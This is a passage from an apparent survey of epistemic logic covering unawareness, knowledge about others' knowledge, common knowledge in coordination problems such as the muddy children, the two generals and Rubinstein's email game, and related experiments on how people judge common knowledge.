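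Hart and colleagues prove that no combination of answers is ever contradictory, however far the questions continue. They take every infinite series of answers as a state and then specify which states Ann can't tell apart. Two states look the same to her if all her own answers from level 1 upwards are the same in both and, wherever her answer is yes, Ben's answer one level below is also the same. (Below level 1, this is the answer about the train.)

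If her answer at some level is yes, Ben's answer one level below is the same in every state she considers possible, so she knows it. If her answer is no, she can't tell the state from another that differs only in Ben's answer one level below, so she doesn't know his answer. The same holds for Ben with the roles reversed. So each series of answers describes a state in which those answers are correct.

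There is a continuum of such series. In unpublished lecture notes, Robert Aumann had already constructed a continuum of states for several people, but in a more complicated way. A language has far fewer finite sentences than there are states, so most of the states have no name. Hart and colleagues conclude that when theorists assume that agents "know the model", this can't mean that the agents can talk about every state in it.

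The result also contrasts with Fine's theorem that, for one person in S4, all orders of ignorance from the second up coincide. If the orders alternate between two people, so that Ann is ignorant whether Ben is ignorant whether Ann is ignorant, and so on, no two of them coincide.

### What oblivion hides about other people

Unlike Hart and colleagues' agents, Dev doesn't have every question in mind, and this limits what he can know about others. He can't think about the 9:15, so he can't think about whether Ann is aware of it, and he doesn't know whether she knows p. At most he can know that she is aware of *something* that he isn't.

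In the lattice of state spaces, this follows from the rule that people never consider states with a richer vocabulary than the state they are in. The states Dev considers possible describe only his kettle. In those states, the states other people consider possible can describe the kettle or nothing at all, but not the train.

Ben's picture of Dev is incomplete too. Ben is aware of the train but has never heard of the kettle. In every state Ben considers possible, Dev has neither in mind. Ben is right that Dev is unaware of the train, but he can't tell that Dev is thinking about something else. Dev can know that Ben is unaware of the kettle.

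Heifetz and colleagues use the same structure to explain a sale that standard theory rules out. The owner of a firm is negotiating with a buyer. The firm is worth 100 talers, plus 10 if it has made an innovation and minus 10 if it faces a lawsuit. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit, and the owner is aware of the lawsuit but not of the innovation. Neither knows whether the event they are aware of has happened.

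| Innovation | Lawsuit | Actual value | Value in the buyer's picture | Value in the owner's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| yes | no | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| no | yes | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| no | no | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The buyer offers 100 talers. As she sees it, the firm is worth either 100 or 110, so she can't lose and may gain. She knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation, and she has never thought of a lawsuit, so she thinks he values the firm at exactly 100 and is indifferent about selling. The owner reasons the same way. As he sees it, the firm is worth either 90 or 100, and he thinks the buyer values it at exactly 100 because she hasn't thought of the lawsuit. They make the deal, each hoping to profit, although any gain for one is a loss for the other.

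In a standard model this couldn't happen if it were common knowledge that both are willing to trade at 100. There would then be a set of states that contains every state either of them considers possible, at any level, and both would be willing to trade at each state in the set. Since whatever is known is true, both consider each of these states possible when they are in it. The buyer is willing only if the firm is worth at least 100 there, and the owner only if it is worth at most 100. So the firm is worth exactly 100 in all these states, and neither can hope for a profit.

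In the lattice, the buyer considers only a version of the actual state that omits the lawsuit. The actual value can therefore be 90 even though every value she considers is at least 100. She has no beliefs about the lawsuit, false or otherwise. The buyer and seller are both willing to trade at 100 in every state of every space, so their willingness is common knowledge.

People often disagree about prices because they make mistakes, and models with false beliefs can also explain speculative trade. In this example, however, everything the buyer and the owner know about each other is true. Each knows that the other is unaware of something, but neither can know what they themselves are unaware of. The example assumes that neither takes the other's unawareness as a reason to suspect their own, though a buyer might well do so and ask for a lower price.

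Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, add probabilities to the model. They show that speculative trade is still possible with a common prior, which roughly means people would agree on the probabilities if they had the same information. But it can't be common certainty that both sides *strictly* prefer to trade. In the example, the buyer and the owner each strictly prefer to trade but think the other is indifferent.

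### Mistakes about what others know

The buyer and the owner overlook things, but they are never wrong about what the other knows. Galanis (2011), in *Unawareness of Theorems*, argues that people do make such mistakes when they lack the idea that would explain how someone else knows something. The example is another version of Holmes and Watson. Watson wonders whether there was an intruder, but the dog hasn't crossed his mind. Holmes knows that the dog would have barked at an intruder, so if it didn't bark, he can infer that there was none. There are three fully described states:

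| State | Intruder | Barking | States Holmes considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | no | yes | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | no | no | only 3 |

Watson's space has two states, "intruder" and "no intruder", and he can't tell which is actual. He has also ruled out every way he can think of for Holmes to have found out, such as asking a policeman. He concludes that Holmes doesn't know either, which is false in state 3.

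The lattice can't represent this. States 2 and 3 both become "no intruder" when the dog is left out. The lattice requires that leaving out detail preserve what people know, as far as the poorer vocabulary can express it. At "no intruder", Holmes would therefore have to know that there was no intruder, because of state 3, and also be unable to tell, because of state 2. One could split "no intruder" into two states, one where Holmes knows and one where he doesn't, but Watson would then have to consider it possible that Holmes knows.

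Galanis therefore drops the condition and describes each person's knowledge separately in each vocabulary. At state 3, Holmes knows in the full vocabulary that there was no intruder, but not in Watson's vocabulary. Richer vocabularies can only add to the knowledge one ascribes to a person, a property Galanis calls "Awareness Leads to Knowledge".

Two people can then disagree about what a third knows. A woman is in a windowless basement while it rains outside. One observer concludes that she can't know it is raining. Another observer knows that the basement has a computer connected to an outdoor camera, and that the woman knows this too, so he concludes that she can find out about the rain and does know. If the first observer had considered that there might be a computer, he would have said only that he wasn't sure.

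In Galanis's model, a person can underestimate what someone else knows but cannot overestimate it. For example, Watson can wrongly think that Holmes doesn't know something, but he is never wrong when he thinks that Holmes does.

Holmes does know, so it is odd to say that Watson "knows" he doesn't. In ordinary English, Watson only believes it. Galanis defends the usage by arguing that Watson is right as far as his vocabulary goes, since a Holmes who hadn't thought of the dog wouldn't know. But Watson's conclusion is about the actual Holmes, and it depends on a further assumption, for example that Watson has thought of everything relevant. Without that assumption, Watson could conclude only that he can't see how Holmes would know.

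Watson's belief can still cost him money. Suppose that state 1 has probability 1/2 and states 2 and 3 have probability 1/4 each. Watson gives "no intruder" a probability of 1/2 and is sure that Holmes does the same, so a bet at even odds looks fair to him. But in state 3, Holmes is certain of winning it.

Awareness sets, the lists of what people have in mind, lead to a different mistake. *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, 2023) illustrates it with two convenience-store owners, here called Gita and Hugo. Each must decide whether to open a new branch, which is risky because prices have risen. Gita has heard of a new wholesaler who charges half the usual price, and Hugo hasn't. Each owner's information settles what the other will do only in the worlds where the wholesaler exists.

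Suppose the wholesaler exists and both owners will expand. Hugo's information implies that Gita knows his decision, and he is aware of both Gita and his decision. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, he therefore explicitly knows that she knows it. But she could know it only because of the wholesaler, and he has never heard of the wholesaler.

Kubono and colleagues solve this the way Kubono and Tojo later handled the geometry exam. From the actual world, Hugo can reach a world without the wholesaler. In that world, Gita doesn't know his decision, so Hugo doesn't know that she knows it.

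What Gita knows about Hugo depends on what she *thinks* he is aware of. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono, 2024) therefore adds an awareness set for each chain of people. In this version of the story, Gita wrongly thinks that Hugo has heard of the wholesaler too, and that he thinks she hasn't.

| Whose awareness | Does it include the wholesaler? |
|---|---|
| Gita's | yes |
| Hugo's | no |
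| Hugo's, as Gita imagines it | yes |
| Gita's, as Hugo imagines it | no |
| Gita's, as she imagines that Hugo imagines it | no |

Everything in a longer chain must also be in the shorter chain it starts with. Gita can't imagine Hugo thinking of something she has never thought of herself. Dev faced the same limit in the lattice.

If Gita explicitly knows that the wholesaler exists, she also explicitly knows that the Hugo she imagines knows she will expand. The real Hugo doesn't know that she will expand. Gita also knows what Hugo will do, while the Hugo she imagines is sure that she doesn't know it. These claims are consistent because the logic has separate operators for the real and the imagined Hugo.

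Kubono argues that Gita has knowledge here and not just belief, because what she knows about the imagined Hugo is always true of the imagined Hugo. This is a weak reason, because Gita wants to predict what her real competitor will do, and she has overestimated the real Hugo. As with Watson, it is more natural to say that she has a false belief.

In the lattice, Gita can be unsure whether Hugo has heard of the wholesaler, but she can't be certain of something false about his awareness. In Kubono's logic, she can be wrong about what he is aware of but never unsure, because each awareness set is the same in all worlds.

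### Knowing that someone is there

People also say that they are "aware" of someone when they know that the person is there. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2026) treats this kind of awareness as knowledge and distinguishes two forms. A self-driving car that detects a pedestrian is aware of that particular person, even if it doesn't know who she is. Philosophers call this awareness *de re*, "of the thing". A self-driving car that detects a siren may be aware that a police car is behind it without knowing which vehicle it is. This is awareness *de dicto*, "of what is said", because it depends on the description "police car".

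They illustrate the difference with two rules about the i17 series of robots. An i17 must introduce itself if a security guard becomes aware of its presence, and a guard must report any sighting of an i17. The first rule is about *de re* awareness, since the guard only has to notice the robot. If he already knew it was an i17, there would be little point in an introduction. The second is about *de dicto* awareness, since he can't be expected to report an i17 he takes for some other robot.

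In Naumov and Pavlova's logic, formulas describe an agent in a world, and different worlds can contain different agents. Let φ be a property such as "is an i17". The two new operators are:

- Rφ, *de re* awareness: some agent in the actual world has property φ, and that same agent is present in every world the observer can't rule out.
- Dφ, *de dicto* awareness: every world the observer can't rule out contains some agent with property φ, though not necessarily the same one.

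We can apply R and D to a guard in three situations. In the first, he sees a robot in the corridor but can't read its series number. The robot is an i17, but he can't rule out a world where it belongs to another series. The robot is present in both worlds, so Rφ is true. In the second world nobody is an i17, so Dφ is false. In the second situation, he has seen nothing, but the entry log shows that an i17 has come in. It could be either of two robots, and the other one stayed outside. Each world contains an i17, so Dφ is true, but neither robot is present in both worlds, so Rφ is false. In the third situation, the robot in the corridor has introduced itself.

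| Situation | Rφ | Dφ |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sees an i17 but can't tell its series | true | false |
| He knows from the log that an i17 is in the building | false | true |
| The i17 that he sees has introduced itself | true | true |

The word "sighting" in the second rule fits only the last situation. Naumov and Pavlova's formula for this rule uses ordinary quantifiers and requires the guard to know of a *particular* robot that it is present and is an i17. Dφ requires less, since the guard with the log satisfies it without having seen anything.

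An agent can lack both forms of awareness without being oblivious. A guard who spends all night wondering whether there is an i17 in the building is thinking about the robot, but he is not aware of one in either sense. The logic also can't describe someone like Dev, because it assumes that everyone knows all logical truths, including those about robots they have never heard of.

The two forms of awareness differ in whether people know that they have them. Anyone who is aware of an i17 *de dicto* knows that she is. The guard in the corridor is aware of an i17 *de re* but doesn't know that he is, because for all he knows the robot belongs to another series.

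*De dicto* and *de re* awareness also differ in how they pass from one person to another. If a supervisor knows that somebody in the building is aware of an i17, in either sense, then she is aware of one *de dicto*, because nobody can be aware of an i17 that isn't there. This resembles the step from K_a K_b p to K_a p. *De re* awareness doesn't pass on like this. The supervisor may see the guard, and the guard may see the robot, without the supervisor knowing that there is a robot.

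Naumov and Pavlova mention a third rule, for an i17 that becomes aware of someone who is aware of *its* presence. The robot only has to know that somebody has noticed it, so its awareness is *de dicto*, but the observer's awareness of the robot is *de re*. The formula DRφ, "aware *de dicto* of someone who is aware *de re* of an i17", doesn't express this rule, because in their logic every agent is aware of itself. A robot that knows it is an i17 would satisfy DRφ even if it were alone in the building. Their formula with quantifiers avoids this by requiring the observer to be someone other than the robot.

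## How many levels of knowledge about knowledge does joint action need?

Knowledge about other people's knowledge matters most when people have to act together. Suppose the 9:15 train is cancelled, and Ann and Ben could share a taxi that neither can afford alone. Both have read the departures board, but Ann doesn't know that Ben has. She may go home because she expects him to wait for the train. If she knows that he has read the board but thinks he doesn't know that she has, she may expect him to go home. However many levels of knowledge they add, the same doubt can arise at the next level.

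Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define a series of operators for such cases. Let p be "the 9:15 is cancelled". For Ann and Ben, with E for "everyone knows" and C for "it is common knowledge",

Ep = K_a p ∧ K_b p

E²p = EEp, E³p = EEEp, and so on

Cp = Ep ∧ E²p ∧ E³p ∧ …

In a model, Eⁿp is true at a world if p is true at every world reachable from it in n steps, where each step may follow any agent's arrow. Cp is true if p is true at every world reachable in any number of steps.

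David Hume may have been the first to connect this kind of knowledge with coordination, in 1740, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions. A driver who knows that red means "stop" isn't safe unless the other drivers know it too, and know that others know it. The sociologist Morris Friedell published a definition, also in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave one in terms of partitions in 1976. Aumann's definition starts with Ann's cell at the actual state, adds every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps the result, and so on. An event is common knowledge if it contains all the states collected in this way.

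### Three muddy children

Alice, Bob and Charlie all have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly and answer truthfully, all at the same time. They all say no the first two times and yes the third time.

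To see why, write each world as three letters for Alice, Bob and Charlie, with m for muddy and c for clean. There are eight worlds, and a child can't tell two worlds apart if they differ only in that child's own forehead. A truthful public announcement removes every world in which it is false and leaves the arrows between the other worlds unchanged. The children's answers work the same way, because everyone hears them.

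| What everyone hears | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The father's announcement | ccc | seven |
| The first "no" from all three | mcc, cmc, ccm | mmc, mcm, cmm, mmm |
| The second "no" from all three | mmc, mcm, cmm | mmm |

In mcc, Alice would see two clean foreheads. Since the father has ruled out ccc, she would know that she was muddy and say yes. All three children say no, which rules out mcc, cmc and ccm. In mmc, Alice would now know that she was muddy because cmc has been ruled out, and Bob would know that he was muddy because mcc has been ruled out. The second round of "no" therefore rules out mmc, mcm and cmm, leaving only mmm. The children's second "no" is true when they say it, but hearing it tells them all that they are muddy.

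Each child could see two muddy foreheads from the start, so the father told them nothing new about the mud. Let q be "at least one child is muddy". Before he spoke, everyone knew q, and everyone knew that everyone knew it, but the third level was missing. Alice couldn't rule out cmm, where she was clean. In that world, Bob couldn't have ruled out ccm, where he was clean too, and there Charlie couldn't have ruled out ccc, where q is false. Getting from mmm to ccc takes three steps, so E²q was true and E³q was false. The announcement removes ccc and makes q true in every remaining world, so q becomes common knowledge.

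The children need only E³q, the first level that the announcement adds. With k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹q is true before the father speaks, and Eᵏq is enough for them to work out the answer. If he asked his question without making the announcement, every child would say no in all eight worlds, so their answers would remove no worlds, however often he asked.

The announcement works because it is public. Fagin and colleagues imagine the father taking each child aside and saying the same sentence in private, which would achieve nothing. They then suppose that each child has secretly hidden a microphone on the others, so each knows the others have heard the sentence. With two muddy children this would be enough, since they lack only the second level of knowledge. With three, Alice would also have to know that Bob knows that Charlie has heard it, and she doesn't know about Bob's microphone. The children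 must also already know a good deal about one another. If Alice thinks Bob may think that Charlie wasn't listening, she can't answer yes to the third question.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

For some tasks, no finite number of levels is enough. In the coordinated attack problem, which Gray posed in 1978, two generals camp on hills above their enemy in a valley. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. Messengers can get lost or be captured, so B sends one back to confirm, A confirms the confirmation, and so on.

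Let p be "A plans to attack at dawn". Let sₙ be the world in which n messages have arrived and the next has been lost. Let z be a world in which A has no plan and sends nothing.

1. In z and in s₀, B has received nothing, so he can't tell them apart.
2. If n is at least 1, the general who sent the nth message can't tell sₙ from sₙ₋₁. In both worlds he has received every earlier reply, sent the nth message and heard nothing since.
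3. So one can get from sₙ to sₙ₋₁, and on down to s₀ and z, in n + 1 steps.
4. Since p is false at z, Eⁿ⁺¹p is false at sₙ. So p isn't common knowledge, however large n is.

There is no shorter route from sₙ to z, so Eⁿp is true at sₙ and each message that arrives adds exactly one level.

This proof covers generals who only confirm each other's last message. Halpern and Moses also give an argument that applies to any plan. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after k + 1 messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since under the plan neither general ever attacks alone, the other would have attacked too, so k messages are enough. Repeating the argument leads to a joint attack with no messages, which is impossible because B wouldn't know about the attack.

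Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) explain how these results are connected in *Common knowledge revisited*. If a plan rules out a lone attack, then whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. But if messages may always fail to arrive, communication can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without it. So neither general ever attacks under such a plan.

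Even a perfectly reliable channel may not produce common knowledge. Suppose each message is certain to arrive within a nanosecond, but the recipient can't tell exactly when it was sent. After one nanosecond, Alice knows that Bob knows she has written. It takes another nanosecond before she knows that he knows that she knows that he knows, and each further step takes another, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and she writes the time on the message, they have common knowledge as soon as the nanosecond is over. Everyone must acquire common knowledge at the same moment, because nobody can know that something is common knowledge unless the others know that too.

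Common knowledge is out of reach even when the infinite list of levels in the definition of C can be replaced by a single finite level. A machine with limited memory has only finitely many internal states, and Fagin and colleagues cite a proof that for a group of such machines common knowledge is the same as Eᵏ for some large k. To get around the problem, they suggest measuring time more coarsely, so that small delays don't count, or asking for less than perfect coordination.

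Parikh, in *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action*, shows that whether the generals need common knowledge depends on what they want. They need it only if neither may be left to fight alone. Suppose instead that B's army is so small that both generals would accept its defeat for a chance to win. A can then order B to attack at dawn and to confirm the order, and tell him that the confirmation will get no reply. B attacks if he receives the order, and A attacks only if he receives the confirmation. A never attacks alone, and if messages usually arrive, they will probably attack together.

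### The electronic mail game

Most people would accept good odds rather than insist on a guarantee, as the generals do. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what players would do if they cared only about their expected payoffs. In his example, two players each choose A or B. They are in one of two games, a or b, and a is more likely. The payoffs depend on two positive amounts, M and L, where L is larger than M.

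| Choices | Payoffs in game a | Payoffs in game b |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | M each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | M each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, −L for B | 0 for A, −L for B |

A is the safe choice because it never leads to a loss. B leads to a gain only if the game is b and the other player also chooses B.

Only player 1 learns which game it is. If it is b, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it, and the computers keep automatically confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has the same small probability ε of getting lost. At the end, each player's screen shows how many messages their own computer has sent.

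- If player 1 sees 0, the game is a. She can't do better than A there, and Rubinstein considers only equilibria in which she chooses it.
- If player 2 sees 0, either the game is a or the first message got lost. Game a is much more likely, and there player 1 chooses A, so he chooses A too.
- If player 1 sees 1, she knows that the game is b. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than a half. In that case player 2 sees 0 and chooses A. If she chose B, she would lose L more than half the time and gain at most M otherwise, so on average she would lose. She chooses A.
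- If player 2 sees 1, he is in the same position with respect to his own last message, and he also chooses A. The same holds for player 1 at 2, and for every higher number.

So the players choose A even after a hundred messages, when they have a hundred levels of knowledge that the game is b. If this were common knowledge, both could choose B and earn M each. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, compare the players to two hikers who see a storm coming and text each other over a poor connection. If the storm is common knowledge, they should both turn back, but with any finite number of levels of knowledge, each should still go to the agreed meeting point at the top.

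The players' problem is that their doubts never get smaller. Whatever number is on the screen, each player thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message didn't arrive. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, describes an alternative from game theory called common p-belief. People have common p-belief in something when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. If p is close to 1, people can act almost as they would with common knowledge. For example, suppose a loudspeaker makes an announcement to Ann and Ben, and each has a 99% chance of hearing it. If both hear it, each is 99% sure that both did, and the higher levels add no further doubt, whereas the computers add a new doubt with each message.

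### Which levels can people reach?

The generals' knowledge is also lopsided. After the first message, B knows that A knows of the plan, but A doesn't know that B does. The operator E hides this difference. In a line of work that began with Parikh (1986), in *Levels of Knowledge in Distributed Computing*, and continued in a 1992 paper with Paul Krasucki, the "level" of p is the set of all strings of knowledge operators that give a true sentence when placed in front of p. (Elsewhere, a level is just the number of operators.) For the generals, with p as "A plans to attack at dawn" and repeated operators left out, the first few sets are:

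| Messages that have arrived | Strings that are true of p | Shortest missing string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | K_a | K_b |
| 1 | K_a, K_b, K_b K_a | K_a K_b |
| 2 | K_a, K_b, K_a K_b, K_b K_a, K_a K_b K_a | K_b K_a K_b |

Since people know only truths, deleting any operator from a true string leaves a true string. If K_a K_b K_a p is true, for example, so are K_b K_a p and K_a p. We can therefore describe a set of true strings by listing the shortest strings missing from it. Graham Higman proved in 1952 that such a list is always finite, so there are only countably many of these sets, and a simple program can check whether a string belongs to a given one. Parikh and Eric Pacuit showed that every set that allows such deletions occurs in some finite model.

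For belief, they found uncountably many possible sets, because beliefs can be false and deleting part of a true string may make it false. Hart and colleagues also found uncountably many states of knowledge for two people, but those states differ in details that Parikh's sets leave out, such as whether Ann knows that Ben does *not* know.

The sets people can reach depend on how they communicate. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, only finite sets are possible, as with the generals. A broadcast can create common knowledge among those who receive it, but broadcasts to n people at a time can't create it among n + 1. Parikh reports that, apart from these limits, people can reach most levels in a suitable scenario.

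He also shows that people don't always want the highest level. If Bob asks Ann by e-mail to collect the children, he only needs to know that she will read the e-mail in time. If he is giving a seminar, he may want her to know about it without feeling obliged to come. He then wants K_b K_a s but not K_a K_b K_a s, where s is "Bob is giving a seminar", so he gets a student to mention the talk to her as if by chance.

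A pedestrian who steps into the road may likewise pretend not to have seen an approaching car. In Parikh's version, if neither gives way, the pedestrian loses 100 and the driver loses 10. If only one of them goes, that person gains 1 and the other gets 0. A driver who knows the pedestrian has seen the car can bully her into waiting, since she has far more to lose. If he thinks she hasn't seen it, he has to stop. Sounding his horn makes the car's presence common knowledge and gives him back his advantage.

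The two people in these examples want different things, but in Parikh's most surprising example, two players want the same thing and common knowledge still doesn't help. Each player picks a whole number. If the numbers differ by more than 1, both players get nothing. Otherwise both get the larger number. Under the usual rules they also get nothing if either number is above 10, but in today's game this limit doesn't apply.

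If the column player doesn't know this, he picks 10. The row player knows about the change and knows that he doesn't, so she picks 11, and both get 11. If he does know about the change, and knows that she knows but thinks he doesn't, he expects her to pick 11. He therefore picks 12, and both get 12. Each further level of knowledge adds 1 to what each player gets. But if the change is common knowledge, there is no highest number to aim for and no ignorant player whose choice they can predict. They could still settle on a conspicuous number such as 100, but the payoffs don't favour it.

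### What people do at each level

For *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers in an online game. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that they earned only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher faced a similar choice.

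The experimenters varied what the players knew about the day's hot dog price. With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker that the price was good, but the baker didn't know whether the butcher had heard. With secondary knowledge, the baker also knew that the butcher knew. With tertiary knowledge, the baker knew that the butcher knew that the baker knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Thomas gave the results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and Pinker gave slightly different figures in a 2016 talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

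| Knowledge | Chose to work together, according to Thomas | According to Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Private | about 15% | about 10% |
| Secondary or tertiary | about 50% | just under half |
| Common | 85% | about 90% |

If the players had followed the reasoning to its end, they would have worked alone when there was no loudspeaker announcement. A baker with secondary knowledge knows that the butcher has heard the price and that the butcher doesn't know the baker has heard it too. The butcher should therefore work alone, and so should the baker. About half took the risk of working together anyway, which suggests that most people don't follow the argument to its end or don't expect their partner to.

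Later studies, mostly by overlapping groups of researchers, found a similar effect of common knowledge on charity, embarrassment and helping in emergencies. In other experiments, people imagined being hunters who could catch large prey together or small prey alone. They were more likely to hunt together after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

All these experiments made the difference between shared and common knowledge easy to notice. Bolander and colleagues designed a game in which 802 participants had to work out the difference themselves. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting for coffee in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. They can't communicate, and if they go to different places, each can lose up to $9.21 of their initial $10 in a single round.

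Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that her colleague will arrive at 9:00, so only the office is safe. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both will be in time, but her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and choose the office, so again only the office is safe. The same argument works for every earlier time. Two players who always went to the office would each have $9.80 left after ten rounds, but the 680 online participants ended with an average of $2.36. Participants chose the canteen about half the time at 8:50 and about 90% of the time at 8:40.

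Afterwards, the experimenters asked participants to imagine agreeing with their colleague on a time when the canteen would be safe. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00.

Choosing the canteen at 8:10 could be sensible. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met there more than 80% of the time, so someone who chose the office early would usually have incurred the penalty. The answers to the questions are better evidence of confusion than the choices. Hardly anyone correctly answered the question about a safe time. That question didn't use the term "common knowledge", so the errors can't be explained by the term's everyday use, in which it can just mean that everybody knows.

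### Computing levels or recognising public events

People are bad at reasoning through levels of knowledge about knowledge. When Parikh tried the muddy children puzzle on his daughter's seventh-grade class, the students couldn't get past the first one or two levels. Yet people often manage to coordinate, and the puzzle suggests how. When the father speaks, the children in the puzzle recognise a situation in which everyone hears him and everyone can tell that everyone does, so they don't have to work through the levels one by one.

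Let p again be "the 9:15 is cancelled", and let s be "the loudspeaker has just announced this to everyone on the platform". Suppose it is clear to all that s implies p, and that whenever s is true, everyone knows s. If s is true, everyone knows it and can infer p, so Ep is true. Everyone also knows that everyone knows s, so E²p is true, and the same step gives every higher level. Someone who recognises such a situation can therefore work out any level when she needs it, without memorising an infinite list.

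In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people draw this inference. In their first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, the two saw a car crash together. In another version, only Edward saw it, and Sally's roommate told her about the crash and that Edward had seen it. Participants rated how certain they were, on a scale up to 100, that Edward had various thoughts about what Sally knew. When the two had witnessed an event together, average certainty was 87.7 for the event itself and fell only to 76.2 for thoughts with two levels of knowledge about knowledge, and to 72.5 for six.

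The experimenters also used a sentence with 18 levels. Because it was far too long for anyone to follow, they asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with, rather than whether Edward was thinking it. One commentator thought that Edward and Sally knew about each other's knowledge however many levels one added, one thought that they didn't, and one had no idea. For public events, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards saw a coffee spill. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% chose the first commentator, compared with 17.5% when neither could see the other.

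So people can judge that a sentence is true without working through its levels. But 17.5% is too high for a case in which neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people combine a limited ability to track levels with a sense of what is public, and sometimes mistake a few levels for all of them. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the study. They thought one of their scenarios justified two levels, until their colleague noticed that it justified only one.

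The studies measured what people believe about fictional characters, which leaves open whether such beliefs guide people's own choices. A public event could also trigger joint action directly. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without needing any knowledge about one another's knowledge.

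## How do agents move from one state to another?

Suppose Dev has never heard of the 9:15, and a colleague asks him whether it is cancelled. He now knows that he doesn't know. He then checks the departures board online and learns that it is cancelled. He has gone from oblivion to recognised ignorance and then to knowledge, and the two steps are different kinds of change.

Let p again be "the 9:15 is cancelled". Dev's awareness-set model leaves open whether p is true. The colleague's question adds p to the list of what Dev has in mind, at every world. It removes no worlds, so he learns nothing about the train. But in every world he considers possible, he knows neither p nor ¬p, and now that he has p in mind he can know this about himself, so KIp is true. The board then removes the worlds where the train is running, which makes Kp and KKp true.

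The changes can also come in the opposite order. If Dev has already glanced at the photo with the departures board in the background, his information implies p before he has thought of the train. On Fagin and Halpern's definition, the colleague's question is then enough for him to know p.

| | Dev's information leaves p open | Dev's information implies p |
|---|---|---|
| p is not in his mind | Oblivion | Oblivion, with implicit knowledge of p |
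| p is in his mind | Recognised ignorance | Knowledge and reflective knowledge |

Learning that p is true moves Dev to the right in this table, and becoming aware of p moves him down. The standard logic of public announcements describes only the move to the right. In this logic, [φ]ψ means "if φ is true, then ψ is true once someone has publicly announced φ". As *Muddy Waters* (2025) points out, [p]K_a p is a law of this logic, although p → K_a p is not, since people don't know every truth. The law works for Ben, but for Dev it leaves out the step of becoming aware of p, because the logic treats everyone who hears an announcement as already having its subject in mind.

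### Football and rugby

*Action models for knowledge and awareness* (van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada, 2012) combines both kinds of change in one logic. In its example, Alfred knows that England played the Netherlands at football yesterday, but not who won. He doesn't follow other sports and is unaware that the English rugby team played too. While looking for the football score, he sees a headline about the English team's complicated rugby match. He is now aware of that match but doesn't know the result. Then he finds the football score and learns that England won 2–1.

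An action model consists of one or more possible actions, with arrows between those that an agent can't tell apart. Each action has a precondition, which must be true for the action to happen. It also has a set A⁺ of atoms that it adds to the agent's awareness, a set A⁻ of atoms that it removes, and new truth values for any atoms that it changes. After the update, each world is a pair (s, e) of an old world s and an action e that can happen there. The agent can't rule out a pair if she could rule out neither the old world nor the action in it. If A(s) is the set of atoms she was aware of at s, her new set is

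A′(s, e) = (A(s) ∪ A⁺(e)) \ A⁻(e).

The simplest action for becoming aware of an atom can always happen, adds the atom to what the agent is aware of, and changes nothing else. This works for Dev, whose model contains worlds where the train is cancelled and worlds where it is running. It goes wrong for Alfred, whose model has two worlds. "England won the football" (f) is true in one and false in the other, while "England won the rugby" (r) is true in both.

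As long as he is unaware of r, its value makes no difference to what he knows, because van Ditmarsch and colleagues use "speculative knowledge". This requires a sentence to stay true in all accessible worlds however we vary the values of the atoms the agent is unaware of. (Explicit knowledge is speculative knowledge plus awareness.) Once r is in his awareness set, its value counts. Since r is true in both worlds, he would come to know that England won even by reading a headline that didn't give the result.

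They therefore use two actions that Alfred can't tell apart. The one that actually happens adds r to his awareness and makes r false. The other can happen only where f is true, and it makes r true. This produces three worlds:

| World | Football (f) | Rugby (r) | Alfred is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | won | not won | both matches |
| Second | won | won | the football only |
| Third | not won | not won | both matches |

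Alfred is now aware of r but ignorant of whether it is true. The football score removes the third world, so he knows f but is still ignorant of whether r is true.

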